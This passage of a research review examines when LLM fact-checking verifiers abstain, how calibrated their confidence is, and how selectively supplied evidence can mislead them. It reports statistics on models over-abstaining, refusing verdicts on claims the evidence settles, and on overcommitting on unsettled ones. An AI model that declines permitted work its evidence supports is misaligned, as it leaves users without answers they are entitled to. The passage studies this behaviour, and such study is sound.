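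| Dataset | Settled claims right, small store | Settled claims right, full collection | NEI claims right, small store | NEI claims right, full collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 57 of 66 | 56 of 66 | 24 of 34 | 6 of 34 |
| FEVER 2.0 | 44 of 62 | 45 of 62 | 25 of 31 | 8 of 31 |
| AVeriTeC | 59 of 87 | 34 of 87 | 6 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

On the Wikipedia datasets, the judge did as well as before on settled claims, but its correct abstentions fell from 49 to 14. Of its 51 errors on NEI claims, 48 were verdicts of "supported" or "refuted" and the other three were failed replies. So although the judge declined too often on some settled claims, it took a side on most claims that the annotators thought Wikipedia couldn't settle. The result was similar on a second set of 714 claims that the team had never used, where the judge was right on 13 of 72 NEI claims from FEVER and 54 of 166 from FEVER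 2.0.

The results with the small stores suggest why. For 39 of the 65 Wikipedia NEI claims, the stores contained nothing about the claim's subject, and the judge got only one of these wrong. For the other 26, the stores contained evidence belonging to a closely related claim, and the judge got 15 wrong. A complete Wikipedia nearly always has something on the subject, so nearly every NEI claim becomes a hard one, as Qiu and colleagues' results with near misses would predict. However, nobody has checked whether the retrieved passages justified some of the extra verdicts, and FEVER's annotators may have missed evidence that a search of the whole snapshot finds.

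On AVeriTeC, the number of correct verdicts fell for both kinds. Only six of 99 claims had a packet containing every page the annotators had cited, so some of the failures on settled claims are probably warranted abstentions scored as errors. The change also replaced the annotators' concise answers with raw page text, which is harder to read. Letting the model search again, with up to eleven model calls per claim, recovered only a few points of the loss, and most of those gains could be due to chance. Two runs on identical requests could differ in 20 or more of the 293 verdicts.

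### A moderator between two debaters

Reading arguments for both sides can make a model abstain wrongly even when the evidence is unchanged. In DebateCV (*Debating Truth*, 2025), one model argues that a claim is true, another argues that it is false, and a third, the moderator, reads the debate and chooses one of AVeriTeC's four verdicts. When Llama 3.1 8B gave the verdict using evidence from a search, a single model wrongly answered NEI at a rate of 4.5% and "conflicting" at 12.6%. The rates for an untrained moderator were about twice as high, at 9.4% and 26.2%, although its overall accuracy was better (53.4% against 45.6%).

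*Debating Truth* attributes this to conformity, with the moderator avoiding contradicting either debater. A simpler explanation is that each debater has to defend its assigned side whatever the evidence, so the moderator always reads a case for both sides, which is naturally described as "conflicting". This fits the finding that "conflicting" increased more than NEI. Telling the moderator about the assigned sides, or letting a debater concede, could help distinguish the two explanations.

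Training the moderator on synthetic debates cut the wrong neutral verdicts to 2.0% and 1.5% and raised accuracy to 72.0%. Those low rates don't show that the trained moderator can still recognise a real conflict, since a model that never answered "conflicting" would also have a rate of zero. In the same evaluation, the trained system matched the reference label on 65.0% of claims even when given no evidence, up from 46.0% before training. NEI is the right verdict when there is no evidence, but it is the reference label for only a small share of AVeriTeC claims, so the trained system must have taken a side without support on more than half of the claims.

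### Why do the studies point in different directions?

Model size may explain some of these refusals, since the 27B Qwen judge declined more often than the 9B one. This comparison is cleaner than most because the two models share a family, packets and prompt. But it covers only two models, both compressed to four bits per parameter to save memory, and the team developed the prompt on the smaller one. Pavlíček and colleagues say that a prompt tuned for the larger model might close the gap. Among the ten judges, the 122B Qwen model declined less often than the 27B one, though the two belong to different Qwen generations.

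Results on question answering also conflict about which models decline too often. Joren and colleagues found that the small models were the ones that abstained despite sufficient text. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a benchmark of answers written from retrieved documents, reports that Claude Sonnet 4 abstained at a rate of 0.259 when the information was sufficient, compared with 0.120 for the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It also reports a tendency to over-abstain in Llama 3.1 8B. Claude Sonnet 4, the model that declined most readily when it shouldn't have, also caught every contradiction in the benchmark's conflict tasks. Its overall over-abstention rate hides a large difference between languages, with 0.370 on the English questions and 0.148 on the Japanese ones.

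Model family explains less of this behavior than one might expect. The 27B Qwen judge and Gemma were both wrong on 124 of the 300 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them, whereas the two Qwen models gave the same wrong verdict on 65 of their 88 shared errors. Nemotron declined more than any other judge in both of the team's studies but hardly abstained in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), which varied how a hint was phrased to models working with retrieved evidence. The Nemotron versions may differ, but such opposite results would be hard to reconcile with a fixed family trait.

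That study is better evidence that wording affects abstention. When the evidence was neutral, a confident statement in the assistant's own earlier turn lowered Gemma's abstention by 32 percentage points. When a user insisted on a claim, abstention rose by 41 points in gpt-oss and 21 in Qwen 3.5 but barely changed in Gemma. The user also asked the model to confirm the claim, and replying that it couldn't counted as abstaining, so the increase may not be due to the pressure itself.

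The two groups that worked with AVeriTeC define "conflicting" differently in their prompts, which changes the right answer. In Xu's prompt, a half-true claim is "conflicting", as in the example about flu deaths. Pavlíček and colleagues instruct the judge to answer "refuted" when one part of a claim is false, and to keep "conflicting" for evidence that both establishes and contradicts the same assertion. They also instruct it to answer NEI when the evidence is partial. A judge that followed these instructions would miss many of AVeriTeC's conflicting labels, which include cherry-picked claims. This probably helps explain why the 9B judge found only 7 of 45 conflicting claims, while Xu's panel found 116 of 150. The 27B judge's totals imply that it answered NEI on at least 22 of the 45, so it often abstained on these claims, but for a reason that doesn't match the label.

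Reasoning can't account for the difference between these two groups, because Pavlíček and colleagues switched it off and Xu switched it off or kept it to a minimum. It could still change both results, though neither study tested this. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models abstained less than the models they were built from, which suggests that a judge with reasoning turned on might decline fewer settled claims and overcommit on more unsettled ones.

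The mix of labels affects the headline result more than the models' behaviour. In Xu's sample, 65% of the claims are NEI or conflicting, so models have many chances to overcommit, whereas 70% of the 300 claims are settled, so models have many chances to decline wrongly. Weighting each judge's success rate per label by the label shares in AVeriTeC's development set gives an accuracy of about 66% for the 9B judge, 59% for the 27B judge, 60% for Gemma and 33% for Nemotron. The smaller Qwen model stays ahead, and the 27B judge falls just below the 61% accuracy of always answering "refuted".

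Comparing rates within each label is fairer. On NEI claims, the Qwen judges' error rates fall within the range for Xu's four newer models. The studies differ on settled claims, where Xu's newer models were right 68% to 87% of the time and the four judges here 27% to 70%. Both groups used annotators' answers as evidence, so failed searches don't explain the difference. Xu's models were mostly larger commercial ones and had a different prompt, and no experiment so far has tested both sets of models with both prompts.

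## Does a verifier's confidence show when it should decline?

Models and prompts differ so much in how readily they abstain that a builder might prefer to decide when to abstain outside the verifier. The verifier would attach a confidence score to each verdict, and the system would withhold every verdict below a threshold. Chow's rule gives the threshold, but only if the scores are accurate probabilities, so that a verdict scored 0.8 has an 80% chance of being right.

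### What makes a confidence score useful?

A verifier is calibrated if its scores have this property at every level. Expected calibration error measures how far a verifier falls short of this. To compute it, researchers sort verdicts into bins by confidence and find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of verdicts that were right. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of all verdicts. The table shows this calculation for 100 invented verdicts.

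| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of all verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 36 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.80 | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The last column adds up to 0.06, so the stated confidence is off by six percentage points on average. This verifier is overconfident in the top two rows and underconfident in the bottom one, but the measure doesn't reflect the direction of the error.

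A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that a threshold will work. If the verifier gave all 100 verdicts a confidence of 0.80, its calibration error would be zero, because 80 of them are right, but no threshold could separate the right verdicts from the wrong ones. Researchers measure that separation with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means the scores separate them no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. The verdicts in the table have an AUROC of 0.64. Halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged but ruin the calibration. A threshold chosen by testing the halved scores on labelled claims would still work, but one taken from Chow's rule would not.

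### Where do the scores come from?

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model how confident it is. A language model also assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so a second score is the probability it gives "refuted" when it writes that verdict. A third is how often its answers agree when it is asked the same question several times with some randomness. These scores can differ widely. A verifier might state a confidence of 0.9 on the one-sided library packet, give the token "refuted" a probability of 0.99, and answer "refuted" in only six runs out of ten.

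Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, found that stated confidence is a poor guide when a model judges claims from memory. They combined two other scores. One is the gap between the probabilities of the "true" and "false" tokens. For the other, the model writes some explanations assuming the claim is true and others assuming it is false, and a separate classifier checks whether the two sets contradict each other. For example, if a model has learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia, it will name Canberra whether it is told to assume that the claim "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is true or false, so its explanations agree.

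On SciFact, the combined score had a calibration error of 13 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, against 24 for stated confidence. On HoVer, the error for GPT-4o mini fell from 39 points to 21, but an average error of 21 points is still too large for Chow's rule. The token score is also flawed by design, because it is set to its maximum of 1 whenever the two most likely tokens mean the same verdict, such as "True" and "true". If these two tokens have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.25, and two spellings of "false" have 0.24 and 0.21, the score is 1 even though the model is nearly undecided.

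Wang and colleagues use the two scores to decide how much searching a claim needs.

| Token score | Agreement of explanations | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Answers from memory without searching |
| High | Low | Searches for the point on which the explanations contradict each other most |
| Low | High | Asks the model what information it lacks and searches for that |
| Low | Low | Searches repeatedly, reviewing the evidence after each round |

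With GPT-4o, this system beat an earlier one that uses the model's stated confidence to guide its searches. The F1 score on false claims rose from 0.58 to 0.62 on SciFact and from 0.66 to 0.76 on HoVer. Smaller models improved less consistently, and GPT-4o mini and Mistral 7B did slightly worse on SciFact's false claims than they had with the earlier system. The two systems also search differently, so better confidence scores may explain only part of the gain.

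Wang and colleagues report scores only for true and false claims, so their experiments do not test abstention. They show when a model can do without a search, not whether it recognises that a search has failed. The first route also returns a verdict without evidence, which is a defect in a verifier even when the verdict is correct.

### Scoring the evidence instead of the model

Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, compute the confidence score from the evidence. A language model splits a claim into conditions and marks the critical ones. A small classifier, the same in every run, then scores how strongly each evidence sentence supports or contradicts each condition. For each critical condition, the system subtracts the strongest contradiction score from the strongest support score. The confidence score is the largest absolute difference among the critical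 conditions.

A score of this kind could reveal a conflict. On the two-sided library packet, the newspaper article strongly supports the claim and the annual report strongly contradicts it, so the difference is close to zero and a verifier using a threshold would withhold its verdict. But the score is the largest difference over all the critical conditions, so it can be high when the evidence is clear on one condition, even if it conflicts on another.

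The researchers ran the system with six language models on SciFact and on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions answered yes, no or maybe. The system can answer NEI or "maybe" and can also withhold any answer with a low score, so coverage here includes NEI answers. The table gives the percentage of the system's returned answers that were wrong.

| Model | SciFact, all answered | SciFact, 90% | SciFact, 80% | PubMedQA, all answered | PubMedQA, 90% | PubMedQA, 80% |
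|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 Large | 60.5 | 55.1 | 49.6 | 44.0 | 45.1 | 46.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.5 | 56.1 | 50.6 | 51.5 | 54.2 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek | 60.0 | 56.1 | 50.6 | 56.0 | 57.5 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.0 | 55.6 | 50.6 | 60.0 | 63.3 | 61.9 |
| Mistral Large | 59.5 | 54.9 | 50.6 | 62.5 | 65.1 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.5 | 55.9 | 50.6 | 65.0 | 67.5 | 65.6 |

With abstention at these coverage levels, error falls by about ten points on SciFact and rises on PubMedQA for all six models. Abdaljalil and colleagues write that abstention reduces error substantially on both benchmarks, often by half, but at these levels that is true of neither. Their summary figures for the whole risk-coverage curve suggest that error falls on PubMedQA once the system answers far fewer questions.

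Another problem is that every claim in the SciFact sample must have had the reference label NEI. A variant of the system that skips the evidence check, and so always answers NEI, scored 100% on the sample, with an F1 averaged over three labels of 0.333. A variant that had to answer supported or refuted scored zero. The 60% in the first column is therefore the rate of overcommitment on claims with insufficient evidence, and the sample cannot be used to test whether the threshold withholds correct verdicts on supported or refuted claims.

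At 80% coverage, nearly all the answers that the threshold withheld were wrong. This is hard to reconcile with the method, because the system answers NEI when it finds neither strong support nor strong contradiction, so correct NEI answers should usually have had the lowest scores and been withheld first. The result needs repeating on a sample with all three labels before anyone relies on it.

The researchers also conclude that abstention matters more than the choice of model. But similar results across models were to be expected, because the language models wrote only the conditions, while the same fixed classifier produced the confidence score and the judgements behind every answer.

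### Do models decline on the hard cases?

A model with an "unknown" option can judge for itself when to decline, instead of relying on a threshold. In *Rethinking LLM Verification*, Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026) tested whether models choose "unknown" in the right cases. They had GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 label each answer option true, false or unknown for 1,000 questions from each of two medical datasets, MedReason and MedQA. For MedReason, the models worked either from memory or from a supplied chain of reasoning based on a medical knowledge graph.

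| Test | Model | Right when forced to choose | Declined when allowed | Right among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedReason, from memory | GPT-5.5 | 88.9% | 2.1% | 89.7% |
| MedReason, from memory | DeepSeek-R1 | 84.3% | 0.3% | 84.5% |
| MedReason, supplied reasoning | GPT-5.5 | 95.6% | 3.2% | 96.0% |
| MedReason, supplied reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 | 93.7% | 3.6% | 94.0% |
| MedQA, from memory | GPT-5.5 | 95.5% | 0.6% | 95.6% |
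| MedQA, from memory | DeepSeek-R1 | 85.8% | 0.0% | 86.9% |

Neither model declined often, and the option to decline barely improved accuracy on the questions they did answer. In the last row, accuracy rose by 1.1 points although the model almost never declined, so changes of this size can come from rerunning the test.

Ranjan and colleagues argue that the abstentions are not random, because the models state lower confidence when they answer "unknown". This is weak evidence, since a model that answers "unknown" is unlikely to state high confidence anyway. A better check is how many of the declined options the model would have got wrong. From memory, GPT-5.5 got 11.1% of the MedReason options wrong when forced to choose and 10.1% when it could decline, while its right answers fell from 88.9% to 87.8%. Roughly half of the options it declined would therefore have been errors, compared with one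 in nine overall. GPT-5.5 seems to decline on harder cases, but it still answered about nine tenths of the options it got wrong when forced to choose.

With supplied reasoning, the same calculation looks worse, because GPT-5.5 lost 2.7 points of right answers and avoided only half a point of wrong ones. Some of those right answers probably had little value, since only one of the four options is correct and answering "false" every time is right about 75% of the time. The models were told to use only the supplied reasoning, so "unknown" may be the better answer when that reasoning doesn't address the option, even if a guess would have scored.

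When GPT-5.5 answered from memory on MedReason, its stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.085 and an AUROC of 0.69. Its confidence was close to its actual accuracy on average, but when a wrong answer was compared with a right one, the wrong answer had the higher confidence about three times out of ten.

A fact-checking system that could answer "uncertain" gave a similar result. In *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, Yang (2026) let GPT-5.4 search the web and scholarly databases and run code before judging 95 claims, 57 true and 38 false. It answered "uncertain" on six and was right on 97.8% of the rest, which Yang presents as a useful trade of coverage for reliability. But the same model with plain web search and no option to decline was right on 97.9% of all 95. Each system gave two wrong verdicts, so the one that could abstain gave six fewer right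 verdicts without making fewer errors.

Yang's system also had a higher calibration error than plain search, 0.051 against 0.010, partly because the scoring counts every "uncertain" as a wrong verdict. The claims were also too easy to be informative, since GPT-5.4 got 96.8% of them right without any tools.

### Confidence when the evidence conflicts

The panel of three models had a calibration error of 0.07 on the 100 supported and refuted claims in Xu's sample, about as good as the invented verifier's above. It judged 28 of the 150 conflicting claims to be supported or refuted, with a mean confidence of 0.902, compared with 0.933 for its 78 correct verdicts on the supported and refuted claims.

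The difference is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.0002) but too small to show when to decline. Of the 28 unwarranted verdicts, 24 had a confidence of at least 0.85 and 16 of at least 0.90. Only a threshold of 0.95 would have stopped nearly all of them (26 of 28), but the average confidence of correct verdicts is also below 0.95.

If the system accepted only verdicts with a confidence of 0.90 or above, then by Xu's figures it would withhold 12 of the 28 unwarranted verdicts on conflicting claims and 13 of the 78 correct verdicts. Even that ratio depends on Xu's unusual mix of claims. At the same rates on AVeriTeC's full development set, where few claims conflict, the threshold would withhold about three unwarranted verdicts and about 55 correct ones.

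The threshold did much better on the panel's other seven errors, only one of which had a confidence of 0.90 or more. Six were on NEI claims, and one confused "supported" with "refuted". Seven errors are too few to prove anything, but they suggest that the panel's confidence falls when evidence is missing and hardly falls when evidence conflicts.

The low calibration error doesn't contradict this, because it was computed only on claims that the evidence settles. None of the 28 verdicts on conflicting claims matched the reference label, so the panel's confidence on those claims was about 90 points too high.

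Xu's explanation is that confidence measures how strongly a model favours its verdict and doesn't show whether the evidence has two sides. The panel's 0.96 on the face-mask claim fairly reflects how sure it could be that the claim is false for most people. The prompt may encourage this reading, because it asks for a confidence between 0 and 1 without saying what the number is the probability of. A model could take it as the chance that the claim is false, but the system needs the chance that "refuted" is the best of the four labels.

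A verifier's confidence gives some indication of when it should decline. Xu used confidence alone to predict which of the three models' individual true-or-false verdicts were on claims labeled "conflicting", with an AUROC of 0.69. The AUROC rose to 0.78 when Xu added a breakdown of each claim from a separate run of Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the three models, which marked each part as supported, refuted, mixed or lacking evidence. Both figures depend on the dataset's "conflicting" labels, which are unconfirmed.

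### Why were the token probabilities close to 1?

Xu checked whether the probabilities of gpt-oss-120b's verdict tokens showed when it had nearly answered "conflicting", and found no sign that they did. Xu first had the model answer with a single letter, but the most likely alternatives to that letter were punctuation marks and sentence fragments, and the other three verdict letters were far less likely. Xu then returned to the full prompt, where the alternatives are the verdict words themselves. Across 279 responses, the lowest probability for the chosen verdict was 0.99998. On the 57 conflicting claims where the model took a side, "conflicting" was never among the 20 most likely tokens.

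This happens because the prompt asks for one to three sentences of reasoning before the verdict. Once the model has written that the evidence shows the claim to be false, "refuted" is almost the only word that can follow. The probability of that word reflects how well it fits the preceding sentences, and any uncertainty about the claim would have affected which sentences the model wrote.

Xu also found that the model's verdicts changed on more than a fifth of the claims when Xu switched hosting services, so a probability of 0.99998 did not mean that a verdict was nearly certain. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by reading the probabilities when the model answers directly. When a model reasons first, repeated runs would be a better guide to its confidence, because each run produces new reasoning.

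*Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) scores a claim without asking the model for a verdict. It compares the probabilities the model assigns to the claim's wording when the context presents it as factual and when the context presents it as non-factual. If the wording is four times as likely in the factual context and both contexts are equally probable beforehand, the claim gets a probability of 0.8. Srey and colleagues prove that errors common to both contexts cancel. For example, an unusual name might make the wording ten times less likely in both contexts, but the ratio, and so the score, would stay the same. But the score reflects what the model learned in training, so it doesn't show whether a particular evidence packet settles the claim.

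### Does confidence hold up on harder questions and in larger models?

A system that searches only when the model is unsure depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on medical questions, so its evidence on claim checking is indirect. On standard exam questions, Qwen 2.5 32B was right 72% of the time from memory. Its token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well (AUROC 0.78), but searching added only 2.4 points of accuracy. On specialist questions with ten options, it was right 15% of the time from memory and searching added 11 points, but its token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.51).

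Stated confidence and agreement between repeated answers also failed on the specialist questions. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.52 on a subset of 200 questions, close to chance, because the model tended to repeat the same wrong answer. Comparing repeated answers can only flag a mistake if the answers vary.

Some of this failure was unavoidable, because a model that is right on 15% of ten-option questions barely beats random guessing, and no confidence score can predict which guesses will be lucky. The AUROC for each set of questions also doesn't measure differences in confidence between sets, which a router could use. If the model were less confident on specialist questions as a group, a single threshold would send most of them to search, even though the scores couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones within that group.

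She and colleagues repeated the test with five larger models, using stated confidence and 200 questions from each set.

| Model | Parameters | Right on standard questions | AUROC, standard | Right on specialist questions | AUROC, specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 229 billion | 87.0% | 0.82 | 31.0% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 397 billion | 94.5% | 0.87 | 57.5% | 0.61 |
| GLM-5.1 | 744 billion | 95.0% | 0.84 | 45.0% | 0.54 |
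| Kimi-K2.6 | 1 trillion | 91.0% | 0.46 | 30.5% | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 96.0% | 0.54 | 41.0% | 0.41 |

The models did much better than guessing on the specialist questions, so luck alone can't explain their results, but only Qwen3.7-Plus's confidence had an AUROC clearly above 0.5. The two largest models had the least informative confidence on both the specialist and the standard questions. The standard-question figures are uncertain because DeepSeek-V4-Pro made only eight mistakes there. The researchers recommend always searching when a model's confidence hasn't been tested on that kind of question, although searching lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on a third, easier set.

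In earlier work on fact-checking, *Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) describes a confidence paradox, in which smaller models are more confident but less accurate than larger ones. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) reports a similar pattern for refusals. Llama 3.1 8B declined to judge only 10% of claims, fewer than larger models did, and was 63% accurate. The paradox matters most to organisations that can afford only small models, because a confidence threshold would let more of those models' errors through.

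The 9- and 27-billion-parameter Qwen judges fit this pattern, since the larger one declined more often and was right more often when it answered. Among the newest models, the developer seems to matter more than the size. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested models on naming the author of an anonymous text and found that Anthropic's Claude models understate their confidence. Claude Opus 5.5 named the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more in 0.4% of its answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 5.1%, and its average stated confidence was 43% when its accuracy was 5%. Naming authors is very different from checking claims, but a threshold tuned on one of these two models would clearly not suit the other.

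## What does evidence prove when someone else has selected it?

A verifier can interpret its evidence correctly and state its confidence accurately, yet still mislead readers if an interested party selected that evidence. Suppose the managers of Millbrook library want fact-checkers to reject the claim that the library cut its opening hours. They could supply the annual report and leave out the newspaper article about the cut. Every passage would be genuine, and "refuted" would be the right verdict on the evidence supplied, but only because the managers had withheld the conflicting article.

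How much such a packet proves depends on what the sender had to choose from, and the packet itself doesn't show this.

### Two supporting items, out of how many?

Suppose a reader gives a claim a probability of 0.5 before seeing any evidence. Each item of evidence supports the claim with probability 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false, independently of the other items. A sender who wants the verdict "supported" may show the reader two items, and both support the claim.

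If the sender drew the two items at random, the probability that both support the claim would be 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 for a true claim and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 for a false one. The claim was equally likely to be true or false beforehand, so Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.84 that it is true.

Now suppose the sender had four items and showed the best two. The reader sees two supporting items unless fewer than two of the four support the claim. The probability of this is 1 − 0.3⁴ − 4 × 0.7 × 0.3³ = 0.916 for a true claim and 1 − 0.7⁴ − 4 × 0.3 × 0.7³ = 0.348 for a false one. The probability that the claim is true is therefore 0.916 / (0.916 + 0.348) = 0.72. With ten items, the same calculation gives 0.54.

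| How the sender got the two items | Chance of two supporting items, true claim | Chance of two supporting items, false claim | Probability that the claim is true | Verifier that answers only above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 0.490 | 0.090 | 0.84 | Answers "supported" |
| Best two of four | 0.916 | 0.348 | 0.72 | Declines |
| Best two of ten | 0.9999 | 0.851 | 0.54 | Declines |

About 85% of the time, a sender who can choose from ten items will find two that support a false claim, so two supporting items are almost no evidence that the claim is true. A verifier that answers only when its probability of being correct is at least 0.8 (Chow's rule with d = 0.2) should answer in the top row and abstain in the other two, although it receives the same two items in all three.

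A reader rarely knows which row applies, but even a slight suspicion of selection matters. Suppose the reader allows a 10% chance that the sender picked the best two of ten items and otherwise assumes a random draw. A selective sender can nearly always produce two supporting items, whereas a random draw produces them 29% of the time. Seeing two such items therefore raises the probability of selection from 10% to 26% and lowers the claim's probability from 0.84 to 0.77. Any initial suspicion above about 5% brings the claim's probability below 0.8.

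A reader who knows how many items the sender had can sometimes learn more from selected evidence than from a random draw. Suppose the sender must show two items, and one supports the claim while the other counts against it. If the two were drawn at random, the claim's probability stays at 0.5. If they are the two most favorable of ten, only one of the ten supports the claim, and its probability falls to about 0.001. Requiring the sender to show more items also helps. If the sender must show five of the ten and all five support the claim, its probability is 0.86, because a false claim rarely has that much support.

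### When is silence bad news?

A sceptical reader can also ask why the sender left something out. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that this scepticism can force a sender to reveal everything.

Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4. The seller knows the quality and can prove it for free, and the buyer pays a price equal to the quality she expects. If no seller proved anything, she would pay the average, 2.5. A seller of quality 3 or 4 would earn more by proving it, so the buyer would learn that a silent seller has quality 1 or 2 and pay only 1.5. A seller of quality 2 would then prove it too. Only a seller of quality 1 would stay silent, so the buyer treats silence as proof of the worst quality. Economists call this process unravelling.

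The argument assumes that the buyer can adjust her price to any small difference in expected quality. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, point out that a sender may not reveal everything when the receiver has only a few possible actions. Suppose the buyer can only buy or not buy, and buys if she expects a quality of at least 3. Sellers of quality 2, 3 and 4 can each prove that their quality is "at least 2". Their average quality is 3, so she buys from all three. The seller of quality 2 makes a sale that a fully informed buyer would refuse, and the better sellers have no reason to prove more.

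A verifier resembles this second buyer because it chooses among a few verdicts. A sender who wants the verdict "supported" needs to show only enough evidence to reach it and gains nothing by revealing more. But the game has other possible outcomes. If the buyer refused to buy without proof of at least 3, sellers who had that proof would show it, so the outcome depends partly on the standard the receiver sets.

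Unravelling also requires the buyer to know that the seller has proof. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) drops that assumption. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) describes this model as one in which the sender has some probability of having no evidence. Silence may then mean that the sender has nothing to disclose, so selective disclosure persists.

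In the pricing example, suppose half of the sellers have never had their product inspected, so they have no results to show. The silent sellers are then the uninspected ones, whose average quality is 2.5, and any inspected sellers who prefer to hide their results. The buyer pays 2.17 for a silent seller's product, and inspected sellers of quality 1 and 2 stay silent because they would earn less by showing their results. If only one seller in ten lacks an inspection, the buyer pays 1.46 for a silent seller's product, and only inspected sellers of quality 1 stay silent.

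Fact-checking is usually closer to Dye's case than to Grossman's and Milgrom's. An annual report could be missing from a packet because the sender withheld it, the search missed it, or the library never published one. A reader can interpret missing evidence only if it would surely have surfaced had it existed, which is the condition AVeriTeC applies to the Shakira claim.

Sometimes silence reveals nothing about the facts even when the sender certainly knows them. In an example from *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (Gieczewski and Titova, 2026), a centrist politician knows whether a left-wing or right-wing challenger would suit the voter better. The voter would prefer the better-suited challenger to the politician, but would rather keep the politician than choose a challenger without knowing which one that is. Revealing the answer would lose the politician the election, so he stays silent whichever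 challenger is better, and his silence is not evidence for either one.

### How far do people correct for selection?

In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) tested these ideas with 414 students at Columbia and New York University. A computer chose a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. Balls from the red urn carried the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities of 45%, 25%, 20% and 10%, and the yellow urn reversed these figures. One student, the sender, saw the urn's colour and some balls drawn from it, then showed some of the balls to another student, the receiver, up to a limit of one or three. The receiver estimated the probability that the urn was red. Senders earned more when this estimate was higher, and receivers earned more when it was more accurate. Senders could hide balls but could not fake them, and both students knew how many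 balls the sender had drawn.

When the sender had drawn only one ball and showed an A, receivers gave red an average probability of 0.82, which matches Bayes' rule (0.45 / 0.55). When the sender had drawn 50 balls and showed an A, the average fell to 0.64. So receivers understood that the A was less informative, but they didn't adjust enough. Fifty draws from the yellow urn almost always include an A, so if every sender had shown one whenever possible, the correct probability would have been 0.50.

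The table gives results from the last 15 of 30 rounds. Farina and colleagues measured how well receivers learned the colour by correlating their guesses with it. The correlation is 0 if the guesses are unrelated to the colour and 1 if they always match it. For comparison, the researchers also calculated the correlation for an ideal reader who knew how senders in that group behaved, and the theoretical correlation if every sender showed the best balls.

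| Balls shown, out of balls drawn | Average guess above the ideal reader's | Correlation, actual receivers | Correlation, ideal reader | Correlation, fully selective senders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 7 points | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| 1 of 10 | 12 points | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| 1 of 50 | 10 points | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Up to 3 of 3 | 5 points | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Up to 3 of 10 | 5 points | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
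| Up to 3 of 50 | 12 points | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.22 |

Receivers were too optimistic in every group, although the five-point gap with three of ten balls could be due to chance. They also guessed 10 to 15 points too high when the sender could have shown every ball but showed none. Senders with a single ball took advantage of this by hiding it about a third of the time. With 10 or 50 balls to choose from, senders almost always showed as many as they could, so requiring this would have changed little.

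Showing three balls instead of one nearly doubled what an ideal reader could learn when the sender had drawn ten balls, but made almost no difference when the sender had drawn 50. So more evidence from an interested party helps only if it is a reasonable share of what that party has.

The senders were also more honest than the theory assumes. When they could show three of their 50 balls, about 17% of them picked the best balls if the urn was red but often showed poor ones if it was yellow, although this earned them less money. Their honesty explains much of the difference between the last two columns for senders with 50 balls. An advocate who selects evidence purely to win would presumably not be this honest, so these results may overstate how much a reader can learn from one.

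Another laboratory experiment, *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, varied how many attributes a sender could disclose. When the limit rose from one to two, senders revealed more unfavourable information because they expected receivers to become more suspicious of whatever remained hidden, but receivers did not. In both experiments, people in the role of reader took too little account of the other side's choices, even in simple games whose rules they knew.

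### Does hearing from both sides solve the problem?

Evidence selected by two opposing advocates can still be misleading. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) describes a pool of observations in which one fifth are 9s and four fifths are 4s, so the true average is 5. One advocate wants a high estimate and shows only 9s, and the other wants a low one and shows only 4s. A display with equal numbers of each averages 6.5.

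A verifier faces the same problem when it receives four passages on each side of a claim but nearly all the available evidence points one way. "Conflicting" would be the right verdict on those eight passages, although the conflict may come mostly from giving both sides equal space.

Cao and Sun propose giving each advocate the same number of slots, with each slot tied to a particular observation. An advocate who withholds an observation leaves its slot empty and can't fill it with a more favorable one. The advocate for a high estimate then fills only a fifth of its slots, and its opponent fills four fifths. The visible observations are again 20% nines and 80% fours, with the correct average of 5. This works in their model even if the reader makes no allowance for selection, but it requires someone to register the observations before either advocate knows what they show. Fact-checkers seldom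 have such a register for evidence on the open web.

### Do language models discount selected evidence?

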